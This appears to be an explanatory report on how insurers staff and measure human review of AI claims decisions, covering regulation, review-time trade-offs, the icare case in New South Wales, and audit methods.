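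Stopping the system also requires people to take over its work. If the example insurer switched off automatic payment, its 1,400 low-tier claims would each need at least a ten-minute review, and the daily workload would rise from 33 to 71 reviewer-days. With 39 reviewers, a five-day stoppage would create a backlog of about 160 reviewer-days, which would take 27 working days to clear. The backlog would be larger if reviewers also lost the AI's help with harder claims. A manager facing that backlog may hesitate to stop a system that is only suspected of errors, so an examiner who asks whether the insurer can stop the system should also ask who would handle the claims.

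Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared planning for the loss of an AI system to planning for the sudden loss of a key employee. The comparison understates the problem if many insurers use the same AI, because they would all lose it at once. Imsirovic warned about this shared dependence on vendors. After the 2022 floods in Australia, some outside claims firms had no capacity left when insurers needed them, and a failure at a major AI company could have the same effect.

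Ongoing testing is useful because a system can change without a new model. Imsirovic described tests by the AI Security Institute in which AI models attempted simulated cyberattacks. Letting them process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their performance by 59% without retraining. An insurer also changes its system when it gives its claims agent more attempts, new tools or wider permissions, and a one-time approval of the model doesn't cover those changes.

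### Europe

EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI governance explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. It covers systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classifies as high-risk, which include most claims handling. Human oversight is one of its main topics, along with fairness, data, record-keeping and explainability. Under the opinion, insurers should first assess how much harm a system could do and then choose measures in proportion, much as under the NAIC bulletin.

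The AI Act's own rules on oversight are more specific. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

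The date makes no difference for most claims, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not deciding their claims. An AI that helps set the price of someone's health insurance therefore falls under Article 14, while one that helps refuse to pay for the same person's operation generally doesn't. This distinction is hard to justify by the harm involved. Data protection law and EIOPA's opinion still apply to the refusal.

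In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority has relied on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. Insurers must handle claims promptly and fairly, not reject them unreasonably, and monitor whether customers get good outcomes. Senior managers are personally accountable for the areas they run. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee criticised this approach as too passive and called for practical guidance by the end of the year. The rules do have the advantage of focusing on results, so an insurer can't defend an unreasonable refusal by showing that a person approved it. But the regulator still has to find the unreasonable refusals, and few customers appeal.

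### Why nobody sets a number

None of the NAIC documents, AM Best's presentation, EIOPA's opinion or the UK's general rules sets a staffing ratio or a minimum review time for claims. Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest. It generally requires at least two people to verify a high-risk system's remote identification of someone by their face or other physical features before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't cover claims, but it shows that lawmakers can prescribe a number of reviewers when they think a mistake is serious enough.

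A fixed ratio of reviewers to claims would be a poor way to regulate claims. If a regulator required one reviewer for every 50 claims a day, the example insurer would need 40, close to the 39 it has. But if twice as many of its claims belonged in the high tier, with the extra claims coming from the low tier, each day's reviews would be a full day's work for 53 people, and 40 could not keep up. Australia's experience in 2022 also supports this, since insurers had fewer claims per worker than in the three years before, and service still broke down.

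A minimum review time has a different weakness, because it would have to be short enough for easy files, such as a claim on a policy that ended years ago. A one-minute minimum would have forced Cigna's doctors to spend 5,000 hours on their 300,000 refusals instead of about 100, which might have made the practice unprofitable for the smallest claims. But one minute isn't enough to read a patient's medical history, and some insurers would treat the minimum as the target. Reviewers could also leave a file open while doing something else.

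Regulators can ask for review times without setting a minimum. Many claims systems already record when a reviewer opens a file and when they decide it, so the figures should be easy to produce. If regulators had asked Cigna for its review times, the average of 1.2 seconds would have given them a reason to investigate years before reporters did.

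## When does faster processing leave too little review?

Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds was obviously too short. It is harder to say whether a 45-minute review can safely shrink to 35. To work that out, an insurer has to count what mistakes cost as well as what it spends on preventing them:

*C* = *F* + *a* × *V* + *w* × *N* + Σ *v* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*)

*C* is the total cost per day. *F* is the fixed cost of evaluation (measuring error rates and testing changes). *V* is the number of claims, and *a* is the cost of automated checks per claim. *N* is the number of reviewers on duty, and *w* is the daily cost of each reviewer. The last term is the total harm from uncaught mistakes across the three tiers. In each tier, *v* is the number of claims, and *p*, *L* and *d* are the error rate, harm and catch rate from the review rule, with *d* set to zero where no one reviews the claims.

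The table applies this to the example insurer, with assumed error rates and a 70% catch rate. It counts every high-tier claim as a proposed refusal and leaves out the few mistakes that audits catch. It also excludes the work caused by the automated checker's flags and the mistakes they reveal.

| Item | Cost per day | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring error rates and testing changes | $2,830 | The insurer |
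| Automated checks | $280 | The insurer |
| 39 reviewers | $15,600 | The insurer |
| Low tier: 1% of 1,400 payments wrong, $300 each | $4,200 | Claimants if underpaid, the insurer if overpaid |
| Middle tier: 2% of 440 wrong, $2,000 each, 30% missed | $5,280 | Claimants if underpaid, the insurer if overpaid |
| High tier: 5% of 160 refusals wrong, $8,000 each, 30% missed | $19,200 | Claimants |

The insurer pays the first three items, about $18,700 a day, and recovers the money from policyholders through premiums. People whose claims were wrongly refused bear the largest item, which doesn't appear in the insurer's accounts.

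### Half as many claims again

If volume rises by half, to 3,000 claims a day, and the insurer hires nobody, the daily workload for its 39 reviewers grows from 33 to 49.5 reviewer-days. Even if they are never idle, they have to cut the 45-minute review to about 35 minutes and the ten-minute review to about eight. If they keep the same share of spare time as before, they have to cut the 45-minute review to 30 minutes.

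The harm from shorter reviews depends on how quickly the catch rate falls. If each minute of review catches the same share of the remaining errors, as in the search formula from the section on risk tiers, the catch rate drops from 70% to 61%. The shorter reviews then let through about $10,700 more harm a day than full-length ones. Eleven more reviewers could prevent this for $4,400.

A review is too short if one more minute would prevent more harm than it costs. At 35 minutes, another minute costs $1.11 and prevents about $4 of harm, so a 35-minute review is too short. The two amounts become equal at about 85 minutes. A 35-minute review is still far better than none, since it costs $39 and prevents about $245 of harm.

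Reviews can also fail without getting shorter. If reviewers grow used to agreeing with the AI, their catch rate on the $8,000 refusals might fall from 0.7 to 0.1, even though the insurer could still truthfully say that a person had looked at every refusal. A 45-minute review would then cost $50 and prevent 0.05 × $8,000 × 0.1 = $40 of harm.

Cutting that review to ten seconds would make it look worthwhile again. It would cost about 19 cents, so it would pay for itself even if it caught only one of every 1,000 wrongful refusals and missed the other 999.

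### How much accuracy does speed cost?

Nobody seems to have published data on this trade-off for insurance claims, but studies of other kinds of checking give some idea. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to look for guns and knives in each X-ray image. Accuracy was 90.4% with ten seconds and 83.7% with five. The five-second group missed more weapons and, to a lesser extent, raised more false alarms. An automated aid that was right 85% of the time didn't remove the effect. Some of the extra misses may be due to the scoring, because an image counted as safe if the person ran out of time.

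The hurried group did worst where people least expected a weapon. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. People with ten seconds were equally accurate everywhere, while people with five seconds were 4.8 percentage points less accurate outside that quarter. A hurried claims reviewer might similarly keep checking dates and amounts, where mistakes are common, but skip the exclusion clause.

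Time pressure can also push people towards the decision that takes less work. US patent examiners get roughly 10% to 15% less time per application with each promotion, according to Wasserman, in *Responses to Questions for the Record*. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. Granting is easier for an examiner because a rejection needs reasons, but for a claims reviewer given an AI-drafted refusal, the easier decision is to sign it.

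It is uncertain how much faster review lowers the catch rate. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that radiologists who read twice as fast overlook 25% more. If this held for claims, halving the 45-minute review would lower the catch rate from 70% to 62.5%. The second half of the review would then prevent $30 of harm and cost $25, so it would barely be worth doing. Under the search formula, halving the review would lower the catch rate to 45%, and the second half would prevent $99 of harm.

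This difference could change the hiring decision. Scaled to the smaller cut from 45 to 35 minutes, the radiology estimate implies about $2,900 of extra harm a day, which is less than the $4,400 for eleven more reviewers. An insurer could test which estimate is more accurate by giving reviewers similar files with different time limits. It should also test days with heavy workloads, because in research cited in the same article, errors rose significantly once radiologists read more than 20 large CT scans a day.

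Some ways of saving time may reduce accuracy only slightly. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people under time pressure saw an AI's advice either before or after making their own initial decision. Seeing it first made them faster, with similar accuracy. Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's therefore slows them down, and it makes most sense for refusals.

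### Limits in other fields

Some professions cap the pace of review. In the US, a person who screens slides for abnormal cells may examine at most 100 in 24 hours, which leaves just under five minutes each over eight hours. Laboratories may not use this maximum as a performance target, according to the federal rule as reproduced in a public comment by ASCT (2012), a professional society for these screeners. Laboratories must also set a limit for each screener based on that person's performance, and reassess it at least every six months. Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), from New York's public health laboratory, would lower the state's cap for gynaecological slides to 80, or six minutes each over eight hours. Breaks and other duties wouldn't count towards the eight hours.

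These caps also depend on the technology. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the US Food and Drug Administration set a limit of 200 slides a day for a machine it approved in 2003 to assist with screening, but a rival system got a limit of 170 five years later. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2016) normally allows airport screeners to watch X-ray images of cabin baggage for 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images.

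Output targets can push reviewers to spend less time on each case. The US Social Security Administration has expected its judges to decide 500 to 700 cases a year since 2007. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the agency hadn't documented how it set the target or formally reviewed it since. Of the 54 judges GAO surveyed, 47 said the target was too high.

The cell-screening rule would suit insurers better than a fixed ratio of reviewers to claims, because it ties each person's limit to their measured performance. The example insurer could cap high-tier reviews at eight a day for anyone who needs 45 minutes to do them well. Managers would then have to handle a rise in volume without shortening those reviews to 35 minutes.

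### Five responses to a growing queue

The table compares the responses at 3,000 claims a day. Except in the row on waiting, each figure is the minimum that stops the queue from growing, and it leaves reviewers no idle time. With the slack the staffing rule recommends, the insurer would need 18 more people instead of 11, at a cost of $7,200 a day.

| Response | What it involves | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
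| Hire | 11 more reviewers, at $4,400 a day | The insurer, then policyholders |
| Review fewer claims | Paying 378 of the 660 middle-tier claims unreviewed, with about $10,600 of extra harm a day | Underpaid claimants, and the insurer when it overpays |
| Review faster | 35 minutes instead of 45, with $2,900 to $10,700 of extra harm a day | Mostly people whose claims it wrongly refuses |
| Let claimants wait | A delay of over five working days after 20 working days, and growing | Claimants |
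| Limit the AI's intake | About 2,360 claims a day go through the AI, and the rest wait or go to other staff | Claimants who wait, and the insurer, which saves less |

Hiring is the best response to lasting growth if the search formula is roughly right. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that hiring can't keep up forever, because staff numbers grow linearly at best while the work can compound. If the review work grew by 30% a year, doubling the staff would be enough for only 2.6 years. Claims are unlikely to grow that fast, since their number depends mostly on accidents and illnesses. But AI makes it easy to write long treatment requests and appeals, so the time needed per file could rise even if the number of files doesn't.

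Reviewing fewer claims does less harm if the insurer can identify the ones that are safest to skip, and that depends on more than the AI's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 3,000 claims a day, a gap that large would mean 288 more ten-minute reviews daily, or eight reviewer-days of work.

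Without more staff, limiting intake mainly moves the queue from after the AI to before it. It also makes little sense for the low tier, which needs almost no review. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes capping the estimated work admitted, based on features software can count, such as the number of pages, so that nobody has to judge a file before admitting it. In health insurance, this cap could delay the sickest patients, who often have the longest files, so urgent requests would need an exemption.

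Faster review is the most tempting response because it's the hardest to notice. Hiring is visible in the budget and waiting in the backlog, but most reports don't show when reviewers spend ten minutes less on a claim.

### What happened in New South Wales

icare is a government agency responsible for about three-quarters of the workers' compensation market in this Australian state. In January 2018 it introduced a system that sorted injured workers into five groups, using an algorithm and some specialist review. Workers in the two lowest groups, an estimated 80% of claims, had no case manager of their own. Software approved low-risk treatments and decided whether to pay invoices.

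EY's *Compliance and Performance Review of the Nominal Insurer* (2019), prepared for the state regulator, reports that the contractor handling the claims was about 40 people short. In May 2019, case managers for riskier injuries had 72 claims each instead of the planned 65, and those for complex injuries had 42 instead of 35.

EY also examined 122 files. Of the 48 that started in the lowest group, where workers should recover within two weeks, 33 later moved to a group for injuries that could keep people off work for more than six weeks. EY chose its sample to cover claims of different lengths, so it probably had more long claims than usual, and the sorting probably failed less often across all claims than in these files. But the delay is damaging however often it happened, because claims that left the lowest group took an average of 90 days to move.

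The share of injured workers back at work after 13 weeks fell by about 10% between March and December 2018. icare blamed factors beyond its control. Dore (2019), in *Independent reviewer report on the Nominal Insurer*, accepted that outside factors had some effect but concluded that the new model was the main cause. Neither review could separate the effect of short staffing from that of poor sorting or inexperienced staff. The contractor also had little financial incentive to get people back to work, since only about 1% of what it could earn depended on doing so, and twice as much depended on staying within its operating budget.

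icare then reversed some of the savings. In 2019 it added 160 staff and an internal team of 86, and planned to give a case manager to everyone likely to miss more than two weeks of work. One stated aim of its later *Nominal Insurer Claims Service Provider Contract* is to increase the number and experience of case managers.

### When the deadline passes

If nobody decides a claim in time, the default outcome determines who bears the consequences of the delay. Under a Tennessee law reproduced by Counsel Stack, a non-urgent prior authorisation request counts as approved if the insurer doesn't respond within seven days. California applies the same rule to prescription drug requests after 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to Public.Law's *Insurance Code section 10123.191*.

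Suppose 100 requests for a $5,000 treatment reach the deadline undecided, and a careful reviewer would have refused 12 of them. If the insurer approves undecided requests by default, it pays $60,000 for those 12. Reviewing all 100 files for 45 minutes each would have cost $5,000.

If the default is refusal, 88 patients are wrongly refused, and few refused patients appeal. The insurer would save money by reviewing the files late, because reviewing them on time would cost the same $5,000 and also oblige it to pay for $440,000 of treatment.

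If requests are approved by default when a deadline passes, an insurer can avoid approving one by refusing it or asking for more information just before the deadline. The default therefore protects patients only if the insurer must do a real review before refusing a request and can't ask for documents it doesn't need.

Paying claims before investigating them also has drawbacks. icare accepted most claims provisionally so that treatment and wage payments could start while staff investigated. Workers got money sooner, but some claims stayed provisional for up to a year, and workers placed in the wrong group still lacked the support they needed. Employers, who fund these payments through their premiums, had raised concerns about 31 of the 122 claims that EY examined, but staff had thoroughly investigated only 14 of those concerns.

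### Measuring whether review is real

The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. At the usual 5% error rate and 70% catch rate, reviewers override 3.5% of refusals. If that rate later falls to 0.7%, the AI may have improved so that only 1% of its refusals are wrong, or its error rate may still be 5%, with reviewers now catching only 14% of its mistakes.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK data protection regulator sees reviewers' routine agreement with an AI's output as a warning sign unless they can show that they genuinely assessed that output.

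A reviewer who rarely corrects the model may be inattentive, or the model may rarely be wrong. Planting errors helps to tell which, because a careful reviewer will still find them. Airports test screeners this way by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners at a European airport found 88% of these images. However, screeners who rated a sample judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario. Some screeners may therefore have learned to spot the fakes, which they have reason to do because those who score too low must retrain. An insurer that plants obvious errors, such as a date that is wrong by ten years, will similarly overestimate how well its reviewers catch real ones.

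The insurer can find the most rushed reviews by checking the time spent on each file, but an average can hide them. Four files reviewed in five minutes each and four in 85 minutes each average 45 minutes. The insurer should also look separately at the files where reviewers agreed with the AI. In the luggage experiment, people took 2.8 seconds to find a weapon and 5.3 seconds to decide that there wasn't one, because they could stop searching once they found something. Likewise, a reviewer who properly confirms a refusal should need at least as much reading time as one who finds a mistake.

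Refusals and approvals also need separate figures. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example from recruitment, where a manager may carefully consider the successful candidate but reject another with one click because of a low automated score.

Agreement between reviewers is informative only if they work independently. *Noise*, a book on inconsistent judgment, describes an experiment in which an insurance company's claims adjusters valued identical claims. According to *How noisy is your company* in strategy+business, the median difference between their valuations was 43%, whereas executives in various industries expected expert judgments to vary by about 10%. Showing adjusters the AI's estimate would probably bring their figures closer together, even if the estimate was far too low.

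Audit samples avoid many of these problems, but their results depend on what auditors count as an error. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, reported for over a decade that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. When veterans appealed decisions that its auditors had found free of errors, nearly three-quarters came back to the agency for further review, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*. The appealed cases weren't typical, so this doesn't mean three-quarters of all decisions were wrong.

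*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023) explains part of the gap. The Board's auditors looked only for errors the Board considered "undebatable", while the court that heard the appeals often sent cases back because the Board hadn't explained its findings well enough. When auditors reported errors in draft decisions, judges could choose not to correct them. GAO also couldn't verify the accuracy rate for two of four years because the Board had lost data.

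The Board picked the audited drafts at random, so researchers could test whether the audits improved them. *Quality review of mass adjudication*, the study behind SIEPR's article, used data on nearly 600,000 cases. Audited decisions were as likely as unaudited ones to be appealed and sent back. Insurers could run the same test by comparing later complaints about audited and unaudited claims. They could also ask outsiders to regrade some files their own auditors had passed.

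### The case for less review

Waiting can do more harm than the mistakes that review prevents. When SIEPR published its article, veterans' disputed claims took an average of seven years to resolve. In one quarter of 2016, an estimated 7% of the cases the benefits agency counted as resolved ended because the veteran died waiting.

Delay also matters for ordinary payments, but the cost equation doesn't include it. A ten-minute review of a middle-tier payment prevents $28 of harm on average and costs $11, for a net gain of $17. If a backlog makes every claimant wait five extra days for that review, the delay outweighs the gain when each day costs the average claimant more than about $3.40. For a proposed refusal of treatment, the net gain is $230, so the threshold is $46 a day. An insurer with a backlog therefore has a good reason to pay more middle-tier claims without review, but a much weaker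 reason to refuse treatment without review.

EY made a similar point about icare. Many injury claims are straightforward, and staff could have fully accepted them at once with little investigation. Provisional acceptance instead left staff with a second decision to make later.

People are also less reliable than advocates of human review often assume. If adjusters differ by 43% on identical claims, an AI that values every claim consistently may treat customers more fairly, as long as its estimates aren't consistently low. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that a lower error rate isn't enough where mistakes are very harmful, because the number of failures still rises if volume grows faster than accuracy improves. This objection is strong when AI creates the extra volume, but weaker for claims that somebody would have to decide anyway, because a lower error rate on those harms fewer people.

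In 2025, US health insurers committed to handling 80% of prior authorisation requests in real time by 2027, according to Chief Healthcare Executive. An insurer that refuses 12% of requests could meet this target by automating only approvals, with people reviewing every refusal and another 8% of requests. At a refusal rate of 18%, people could review only another 2% besides the refusals. An insurer that refuses more than 20% would have to issue some refusals in real time to meet the target, too quickly for anyone to read the file.
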